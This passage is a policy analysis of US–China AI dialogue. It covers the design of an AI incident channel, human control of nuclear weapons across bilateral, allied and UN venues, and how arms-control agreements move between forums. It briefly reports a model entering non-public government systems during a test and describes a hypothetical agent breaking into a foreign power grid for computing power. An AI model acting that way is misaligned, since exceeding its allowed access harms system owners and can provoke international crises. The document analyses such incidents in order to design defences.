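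At the Washington summit later that week, the presidents agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries, in which the White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing expected it "in November".

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel between them, and reports that they signed a binding AI pact are wrong. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the word "pact" but describes only these two measures, with no agreed threshold for using the channel. The US trade representative said that the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. A separate plan for the two militaries may have added to the confusion.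 Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two sides agreed to later sign a memorandum on crisis communication. They were still negotiating it in mid-November, slowed by divisions within the US administration, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Tserkovny (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*.

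On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards announced their understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent said in September that the talks would be in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). Two days before the leaders met there, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a session or its results. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation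 as the session. The presidents could have endorsed the channel in that conversation, but they are unlikely to have settled how it would work.

Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The meeting is not specifically for AI talks, but the presidents could use it to name the officials in charge and give them a deadline for defining an incident. They will also have to deal with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

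### Designing an incident channel

The governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Earlier agreements offer some answers.

Negotiators should first agree on which events require notification. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty depended on the danger of misreading the event, so neither side had to prove what had caused it. An AI channel could similarly cover any event in which a model acts outside its developer's control and either affects the other country or could look like an attack on it.

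The threshold for sending an alert should be low. If a misreading would do 100 units of harm and sending an alert would do 2, through embarrassment and lost secrets, an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2 percent. That could produce a lot of alerts, so the two sides need grades of urgency. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists shared risk grades as the first practical task for the talks. The grades and deadlines below are illustrative.

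| Grade | Example | First alert after the government learns of it | Acknowledgement due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent is active in the other country's power grid or military network | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Serious | An agent entered a system in the other country, but its developer has stopped it | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Watch | A developer has lost track of a dangerous model, with no known effect abroad | 3 days | 1 working day |

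Each government also needs a desk staffed around the clock. Its staff should have advance permission to acknowledge an alert and pass on technical facts, because a call can go unanswered if they must wait for a minister's approval. A senior official should take over if the facts suggest an attack or if either side is considering retaliation. Technical staff should sit beside the diplomats, who may not know whether an agent that has stopped sending traffic has also stopped running.

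The desks must be able to tell a real alert from a forged one. For the 1963 hotline, each government delivered encryption keys to the other through its embassy. An AI channel could exchange keys for text messages the same way and confirm urgent messages over a second line. A voice call alone would be a poor choice now that software can imitate an official's voice.

Deadlines between governments are useful only if companies report quickly to their own government. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company took the full 15 days, a one-hour deadline for the government would make little difference. Both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report possible foreign effects within hours.

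The first alert should include the time of the incident, the systems affected, the network addresses the agent used and whether it is still running. The sender could withhold the model's parameters, training methods and most of its instructions. Deciding what to share is harder if the agent broke in through a previously unknown software flaw, because the victim needs the details to repair its systems but could also use them to attack others. The sender could give the details to the software's maker at the same time, so that a repair reaches everyone sooner.

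Both sides should send test messages every day and hold a few unannounced drills a year, including some at night and on holidays. Xiao has also proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. At an annual meeting, the two sides could compare response times and discuss incidents that one side learned about without an alert from the other. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for failing to report. Requiring the side that failed to report to explain why at that meeting would be a realistic start, because a harsher penalty might make governments deny incidents.

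### An agent that breaks in during a test

EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills, and a configuration error connects the agent to the internet. The agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network in search of computing power. The developer notices after an hour, stops the agent, saves its logs and calls the American desk. An hour later the desk sends a "serious" alert with the agent's network addresses. The Chinese desk acknowledges the alert within 30 minutes and asks the electricity company to look for copies of the agent. By the next morning the two sides have compared logs.

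Without an alert, Chinese engineers might see only that an intruder from an American data centre was inside their power network. Xiao warns that technical malfunctions may become harder to distinguish from deliberate attacks. If Beijing publicly accused Washington before checking, both governments would find it harder to back down.

Beijing should not automatically believe an American explanation, since a real attacker would also claim an accident. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before China finds the intrusion, because an attacker would be reluctant to warn its target. Suppose China initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50 percent, and expects an early alert after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks. Bayes' rule then gives the first two results in the table. The last two assume that Washington would claim an accident after every real accident and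 90 percent of attacks, and could then produce matching logs in 90 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks.

| What China knows | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| The United States sent an alert before China found the intrusion | 8% |
| China found the intrusion first | 70% |
| China found it first, and Washington then said it was an accident | 68% |
| Washington also supplied logs that matched China's own | 32% |

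If China would retaliate once it put the chance of an attack above 40 percent, an early alert would prevent retaliation, but a late denial would not. The logs would reduce the danger again if China waited for them. So the two sides should agree beforehand on how long the victim will wait before it retaliates and which records the other side must preserve. The victim could still disconnect its systems and remove the intruder immediately.

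### How a two-state channel can fail

A government can suspend a channel to show anger about something else. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Both governments may want to remain able to suspend political meetings this way. They could still agree in writing to keep the incident desks open when other talks stop, and have each desk acknowledge test messages every day, so that a suspension would visibly break a specific promise.

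Putting the wrong ministry in charge also damages a channel, though more gradually. The Treasury leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations. Trump listens to him, but Asia Society warns that his small staff will struggle to coordinate the other agencies involved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's deepest expertise in testing advanced models, but it cannot order a company to delay a release. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Each country could appoint a senior political lead with a technical deputy, and tell the other which agency will act on an alert.

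Elections can remove the people who know how the channel works. The Geneva talks did not survive the change of American administration in 2025, and Asia Society blames the lack of an institution with both expertise and authority. Staff can also leave between elections, as in April 2026, when the White House pushed out the testing centre's new head after four days. Career officials with a written procedure would give the channel a better chance of lasting, as naval officers did for the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

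Either government may also use the channel as leverage, especially while the same officials negotiate tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to exclude export controls and to consist of technical exchanges in which neither side demands concessions. They are right about the incident desk, since both countries would lose if one withheld a warning to get a better deal on chips. Their approach is too narrow for the wider dialogue, because a limit on dangerous training would require both governments to give something up. In July they also thought an agreed crisis mechanism with defined red lines was too much to expect in the next phase. The September agreement promised a channel but left the red lines undefined.

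Allies may fear that the two powers will make a deal without consulting them. Turkey was left out of the private 1962 bargain over the missiles on its territory. Some Chinese scholars have a similar concern about developing countries. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, for example, argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Washington and Beijing can keep individual alerts private but publicly promise not to use the channel to negotiate about other countries. The channel will not help in a case like Australia's unless they also promise to warn other affected countries.

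## One promise in three venues: human control of nuclear weapons

Comparisons between venues usually confuse the effect of the forum with the effect of the subject. The G7's voluntary code for companies and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, for example, differ in both. The promise that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons allows a closer comparison, because governments have made or debated versions of it bilaterally, in a small group and at the United Nations since 2022.

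The versions differ in how much of a nuclear decision they cover. Satellites and radars watch for an attack, and staff and computers judge whether a warning is real. Advisers then present options to the leader, who decides, and crews carry out the order. An early mistake can mislead the leader. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and reported it as a false alarm. If software had judged the warning and passed only its conclusion upwards, a human would still have made the final decision, but without Petrov's doubts.

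Human control therefore protects against machine error only as far as the human is willing to disagree with the machine. It removes only a tenth of the danger from false warnings if the leader would act on 90 percent of them, but nine-tenths if the leader would act on 10 percent.

### The Lima statement

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans must stay in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) covers the promise in one sentence, and the next adds only that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

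The promise covers the decision to use the weapons. It does not mention early warning or the software that might recommend a response, and it does not define human control. A president who had three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy it. Sun (2026), though sympathetic, stretches the wording in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* to a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, which could also include storage, targeting and communications.

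The Lima statement created no legal obligation. MacCarthy and Schonander call it a mutual declaration and note that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Under the earlier model of reciprocity, neither side expected to gain by cheating, so the promise needed no threat of punishment.

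That makes the Lima promise easy to keep but limits what it achieved. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing control of its nuclear weapons to AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he justified the statement as a basic principle to build on and a sign that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on something in this area.

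Even so, agreement took a year. Sullivan said the two sides did not have it when the presidents met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. In September 2024, at the REAIM summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document containing a broader pledge, which GZERO Media reported was to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later China accepted the Lima sentence. Beijing may have preferred the narrower wording, or it may have preferred a meeting of equals to a summit hosted by an American ally. The wording and the venue changed at the same time, so China's acceptance does not show which mattered.

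With no follow-on talks by May 2026, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, still recommended that experts from both sides work out what human control requires in practice. Sun suggests doing this by breaking nuclear systems and crisis scenarios into steps, identifying the risk at each one and looking for limits both countries could accept. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, partly because AI may also bring benefits there.

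### The understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. Bessent said in his television interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reports. He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the understanding overlaps with Lima. But a human can be "involved" without being in control, for instance by passing on an order that software has drafted. Bessent's wording also concerns the launch of an operation, so a general could satisfy it by approving an attack and then leaving thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

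Chinese accounts do not match his so far. By early December, Beijing did not appear to have published the understanding or confirmed his wording. In Shenzhen, Xi publicly asked for coordination on AI security risks, which is much more general. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson promised in July to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI. That was four months before the Shenzhen meeting, so it cannot confirm what the leaders agreed there.

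After Lima, each government put the promise in its own summary, so either could quote the other's words back to it, but only the American side is on record about Shenzhen. If a Chinese autonomous weapon later started a clash, Washington might accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing never thought it had made in those terms. A sentence from the Chinese Foreign Ministry would reduce that risk and require almost nothing of Beijing.

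The understanding also needs to reach the armed forces, which Bessent, as Treasury secretary, does not command. CNAS had proposed in May that the presidents agree on principles and then order their militaries to develop them. It suggested practical cases to discuss, such as an AI system that attacks the wrong computer network or a collision between the two countries' drone ships.

### Three allies and the other nuclear powers

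In July 2022, two years before Lima, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise. In a paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they committed to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This covers early warning and advice to the leader ("informing") and what happens after the order ("executing"), but leaves each government to judge which actions are "critical".

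| Step in a nuclear decision | Lima, 2024 | Three-power commitment, 2022 | UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Probably covered |
| Recommending a response | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Probably covered |
| Deciding to use the weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Unclear | Covered if "critical" | Covered, at least for communications |

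The three governments are close allies and described the promise as long-standing policy, so the group mostly recorded an existing agreement. The United States then proposed the promise to a larger group in a February 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. Most of those countries have no nuclear weapons, which probably made the promise easy to omit.

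The 2022 promise has outlasted a change of governing party in Britain in 2024 and a change of president in the United States in 2025. The three countries repeated it on 31 October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Sullivan had admitted after Lima that he had no assurance Trump would keep to the statement made there. A year later, Trump's diplomats endorsed the broader 2022 promise, which the Biden administration had also made.

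These three states, along with China and Russia, are the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises. The five consult each other regularly, and in January 2022 they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That declaration did not mention AI. Their officials met in Cairo in June 2023 to discuss nuclear doctrines and ways to reduce risk, but the group does not appear to have issued a joint promise on human control since. In May 2026, Sun was still proposing that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle.

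Russia is the only one of the five without a comparable public commitment. Its delegate explained why in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He said that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance of nuclear forces, and that such sensitive talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called commitments premature while governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control.

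The point about definitions is fair, and some supporters of stronger rules agree with it. The argument for a wider discussion is less convincing, because Russia has also voted against the UN's broader resolutions on military AI. Russia does work through the UN on AI when the subject suits it. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the text leaves out military uses.

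Russia's history also makes the promise more than a formality. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an American strike killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and links to the high command failed, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. By most accounts, the designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the crew. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although that may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

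Both cases weaken the assumption that every state has its own reasons to keep humans in charge. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a motive to automate its response, so the promise is least secure in the states and crises where it would matter most.

### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

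In the resolution, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI in these systems will not initiate a decision to use the weapons, and to volunteer information to other governments about how they apply those policies. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, despite the strong word "demands".

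A second resolution, on military AI generally, asks states to address the technology's opportunities and risks and provides for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The 2025 results below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2024 result is the committee vote the United Nations reported.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
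|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military domain, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The resolution on nuclear command passed with 118 votes in favour, but none came from the nuclear-armed states it would apply to. Six of the nine voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that the rest abstained, which means China, India and Pakistan.

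Britain, France and the United States opposed the text, objecting that it gave too little weight to the possible benefits of AI, but repeated their own promise of human control in the same paragraph. India abstained but said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It thought the subject was too complex for the present text and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, also abstained and asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities. China's statement before the committee vote dealt with a different resolution.

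Mexico had already softened the draft to win support. Egypt voted for the result but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers had still rejected it. Switzerland, another supporter, thought the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about the next steps. The concessions probably won over some undecided states, but they won over none of the states that would have to change their systems.

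The resolution may still have some effect. Australia said the resolution sent a "demand signal" about what other countries expect. A government explaining a no vote may also restate its promise in public, as the three allies did. Without that restatement, there would be less evidence that the Trump administration accepts the 2022 wording.

The United States voted for the military-domain resolution in 2024 but, after a change of administration, voted against it in 2025 (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said that Washington would reject any UN attempt to assert control over AI, and that the resolution could lead to centralised control over the technology and over American forces. It also welcomed talks on the subject with other countries outside the UN. The resolution only set up informal discussions, so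 the fear of control looks exaggerated, but the explanation makes clear that the United States objected partly to the venue.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's review conference falls between the small group and the General Assembly in membership. Nearly every state is a party, including the five recognised nuclear powers, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties review the treaty about every five years and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus. A text on human control would therefore need Russia's acceptance, whereas the General Assembly could adopt Mexico's resolution without it.

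The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. In a comment on 13 May, Messmer (2026), who directs the international security programme at the London institute Chatham House, mentioned reports of an emerging consensus there. She argued that Trump and Xi could help by reaffirming the Lima promise at their meeting in Beijing that week. Such reports indicate support during the talks, but they do not prove that the parties adopted a commitment on AI. At the previous conference, in 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document on the last day, after weeks of work, over the document's references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

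Because the parties at a review conference decide by consensus, even a weak sentence on human control in a final document would put all five recognised nuclear powers on record together, which the Assembly's vote could not do. That would be worth more than another resolution with 118 supporters, although it would leave out four nuclear-armed states.

### Comparing the results

The table's warhead shares use Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates for January 2025, when nine states held about 12,240 warheads. The table compares promises and adopted texts, so it omits the review conference.

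| | Lima | Shenzhen | Three-power commitment | UN resolution on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a year | Not public | Not public | Five months |
| Participation | 2 states with 47% of warheads | The same 2, by the American account | 3 states with 46% of warheads | 118 states with no warheads |
| Precision | One clear but narrow sentence | Wording varies within one interview | Covers advice and execution, if "critical" | Covers whole systems, with few definitions |
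| Legal force | None | None | None | None |
| Means of checking | None | None | None | Voluntary reports on policy |
| After a change of government | Overlaps with Shenzhen, but no follow-on talks by May 2026 | Not yet tested | Repeated in 2025 | Not yet tested |

The General Assembly, the largest forum, acted faster than the United States and China did bilaterally. Mexico needed only a majority and could go ahead without the nuclear powers, while Biden needed Xi's agreement. The resolution would have failed if it had required the consent of all nine nuclear-armed states. The Assembly therefore took five months to state an expectation, whereas it took a year to get the promise made in Lima from a state that has the weapons.

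None of the venues produced a way to check the promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need access to secret command software and procedures to learn how far a leader relies on AI. Few governments would allow that in a group of any size. Published doctrine is easier to examine, and officials could also ask about staffing, training and how long crews have to question a warning. The answers would not prove compliance, but they would make a false promise harder to maintain.

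The three allies' commitment looks strongest on precision and survival, but the small size of the group doesn't explain this, since the allies already agreed and Russia and China did not take part. Adding the Lima commitment to the 2022 promise brings in China and raises the share of warheads under some public commitment to 51 percent. Russia holds almost all the rest, and no choice among these venues has yet made up for its absence.

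The venues also influenced one another, so their results are not independent. Mexico's resolution cites both Lima and the allies' commitment, and the allies repeated their promise because of the resolution. One promise also does not establish a general rule, especially a promise that most nuclear powers find easy to keep. A limit on AI training would require them to give up something they want, and two countries that could agree on Lima might fail to agree on such a limit.

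To separate the effect of wording from that of venue, China and the United States could put the exact Lima sentence to a vote in the General Assembly. If Russia and the other nuclear powers supported it, the main obstacle was probably the wording of Mexico's resolution, but the venue was the obstacle if Washington refused to sponsor a promise it had already made.

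## Moving an agreement from one venue to another

Governments have often started an agreement in one forum and then widened or tightened it in another. Some powerful states negotiated first in groups of two or three and then invited the rest. Other governments left a large forum because a few members were blocking the agreement.

### From a few founders to many members

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent almost five years trying to ban nuclear tests, first among themselves in Geneva and later in a committee of 18 states. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 11 days of talks in Moscow. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. They signed it on 5 August and opened it to all states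 three days later, and more than 100 signed within months.

Each founder of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty collected signatures in its own capital, so a government that Moscow did not recognise could sign in Washington, as Taiwan's did. An AI agreement that needs Taiwan could copy this method, but Beijing, which stayed out of the 1963 treaty, would have to tolerate the arrangement this time.

France and China refused to join the treaty. The founders had already tested hundreds of weapons and could continue underground, so China saw the treaty as an attempt to protect their monopoly. The founders also kept a veto over amendments. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

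Washington and Moscow had to concede more to other states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the 18-state committee, with the article on inspections left blank. Over the next ten months, states without nuclear weapons won stronger rights to civilian nuclear technology, a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and a 25-year limit on the treaty's initial term. The UN General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China did not join until 1992, and India has never joined, objecting that the treaty lets five states keep weapons it denies to everyone else.

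In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002, but the agreement never took effect. Under an earlier memorandum, the two sides had exchanged data on their stocks and visited each other's sites. This gave practical experience of inspections to negotiators in Geneva, where about 40 states were working on a global ban. The United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the ban. Many developing countries objected to this privilege, and Bush dropped the demand in May 1991.

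The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

### Out of a blocked forum

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) examines three treaties that states negotiated after a consensus-based forum had disappointed them. The first concerned landmines. In 1996, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, tightened the treaty's rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, 75 states met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban.

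Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to negotiate a treaty in 1997 could take full part in the final talks, and others could only observe. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the negotiators never needed to vote. They started with the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine and deleted the word "primarily", which could have exempted mines with a second purpose. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September, and 121 states signed it in December.

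Norway used the same method after states at a 2006 CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the aim of a ban, and 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. A small core group wrote the drafts without bracketed alternatives, so delegations did not spend the talks choosing between rival wordings.

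States used the General Assembly to pursue a ban on nuclear weapons. In 2016, 123 of them voted to convene negotiations, and the conference adopted a ban in July 2017 after about four weeks of talks. No nuclear-armed state took part. One state voted against the treaty, which would have been enough to block it under a consensus rule.

| Agreement | Who started it | What they carried over | Who joined | Main absentees |
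|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 states | The whole text | More than 100 signatories within months | China, France |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 2 states | A joint draft, which others amended | Nearly every state | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Many states, with a parallel US–Soviet accord | Experience of inspections and data exchange | 193 parties | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
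| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 75 states at the first meeting | The CCW definition of a mine, with one word removed | 121 signatories in December 1997 | China, Russia, United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 46 states | The structure of the Mine Ban Treaty | 110 parties by 2022 | China, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 123 states voting for talks | The humanitarian approach of the two treaties above | 68 parties by October 2022 | All nuclear-armed states |

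The mine and cluster munition treaties achieved a lot without the major powers. By 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, the Mine Ban Treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines. Parties to the cluster munition treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, and none was reported to have used the weapon since 2008. Human Rights Watch also found that many countries outside that treaty were phasing the weapon out.

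War has since tested both treaties. Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined the cluster munition treaty, used cluster munitions after the 2022 invasion, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left that treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined. A treaty that the members' main rival has not joined can last for decades while members feel safe, but it is fragile once that rival threatens them.

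The CCW continued to function after states took one subject elsewhere. Its parties agreed a new protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, and its weaker mine rules of 1996 bind China, Russia and the United States. But a strict outside treaty can make it harder to agree on weaker rules for the states that don't join it. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, mainly because they feared it would legitimise weapons that the 2008 treaty had banned.

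The record also makes moving look more successful than it is, because Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for an autonomous weapons treaty, chose three efforts that ended in treaties. Other efforts failed, including the European Union's code of conduct for space activities. The EU drafted the code in 2008, but talks on it in New York collapsed in July 2015. Many governments complained that the EU had written the text without them and had no UN mandate for the negotiations.

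### What makes a transfer succeed

Newcomers are more likely to accept a text if they can still change it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues note in *Global AI governance* (2024) that states left out of drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and asked for a UN process instead. Russia refused to ratify the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime and took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a separate convention in December 2024. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The new convention repeats many of the older one's definitions and offences, so part of the objection was to who had written them. But its rules on sharing electronic evidence are wider, and rights groups fear they will help repressive governments.

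Joining should also bring benefits that outsiders cannot get. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-parties, which gave chemical companies a reason to press their governments to ratify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty offered few such benefits, but it still attracted many members because most had no nuclear weapons to test and gave up almost nothing by joining. France and China, which had nuclear programmes to protect, stayed out. An AI agreement could likewise attract many members but not the next state able to build a frontier model.

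Founders have to keep their own promises too. The nuclear powers had promised disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their slow progress was one reason so many states turned to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, but they kept destroying them under inspection. Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and no party left the convention over the delay.

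If Washington and Beijing want other countries to adopt their planned incident-warning system, they should first use it themselves for a year. They could then publish the reporting form and invite others to propose changes before joining. Asking others to sign a finished text would be faster, but it would also invite the complaint that defeated the space code, that countries had no say in drafting it.

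### One central body or many

Governments would need fewer of these transfers if one organisation governed AI. Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade and environmental agreements to see what centralisation would bring. A central body has more influence over states and can save poorer governments the expense of attending many meetings. It can also prevent rules from working against each other, as happened when the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases.

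The drawbacks of a central body are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 percent tariff cut. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38 percent cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, no other institution may be ready to take over. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed body could be worse than having many uncoordinated ones.

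In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that one organisation could do everything AI requires. They identify four functions that may each need different members: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. They want governments to negotiate shared principles at the outset to limit gaps and contradictions.

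Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them, because rivalry and institutional gridlock would hamper any ambitious new organisation. They acknowledge that these bodies are weak. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to apply its policy tools. Shared principles can also hide disagreement. Every G20 member endorses fairness in AI, yet the EU and China reach opposite conclusions about whether some uses of facial recognition are fair.

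Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without central direction. The events of 2025 and 2026 give a mixed result:

- **Conflict:** The US State Department drafted a letter telling partners to choose between Pax Silica and rival frameworks.
- **Coordination:** The OECD runs the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct, and the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command cites promises that smaller groups had made.
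- **Gaps:** No body has rules that limit how the United States or China trains frontier models.

Klein and Patrick were right to expect many bodies and rivalry between China and the United States, but that does not prove the arrangement works well. Strengthening existing bodies has worked best for voluntary reporting, where members mostly agree on the purpose. It would do much less for the autonomous weapons talks, because more staff or better links with other forums would not remove Russia's veto.

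A central body with real authority would face the same rivalry from the start. Washington opposed the World AI Cooperation Organization before it had any record, and the UN Global Dialogue attracted wide attendance partly because it cannot impose anything. For now, it is better to give each body a clear task and make its texts easy for others to adopt. Kerry and colleagues add that some duplication is useful because governments can see which version works. Duplication is reasonable for testing methods but risky for incident reporting, where two incompatible systems could delay a warning.

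### When forum shopping helps

When several bodies could handle an issue, governments can choose the one that suits them, and strong states are usually better at this. Cihon and colleagues describe how developed countries resisted discussing intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body. They moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. The United States has made most of the successful moves of this kind. A government can also choose a powerless forum to satisfy voters who want action.

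Recent events support this criticism. The United States rejected the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI but welcomed talks outside the UN. Russia also opposed the resolution and later promoted an AI resolution that omits military uses. Each government preferred a setting where its own armed forces would face fewer demands.

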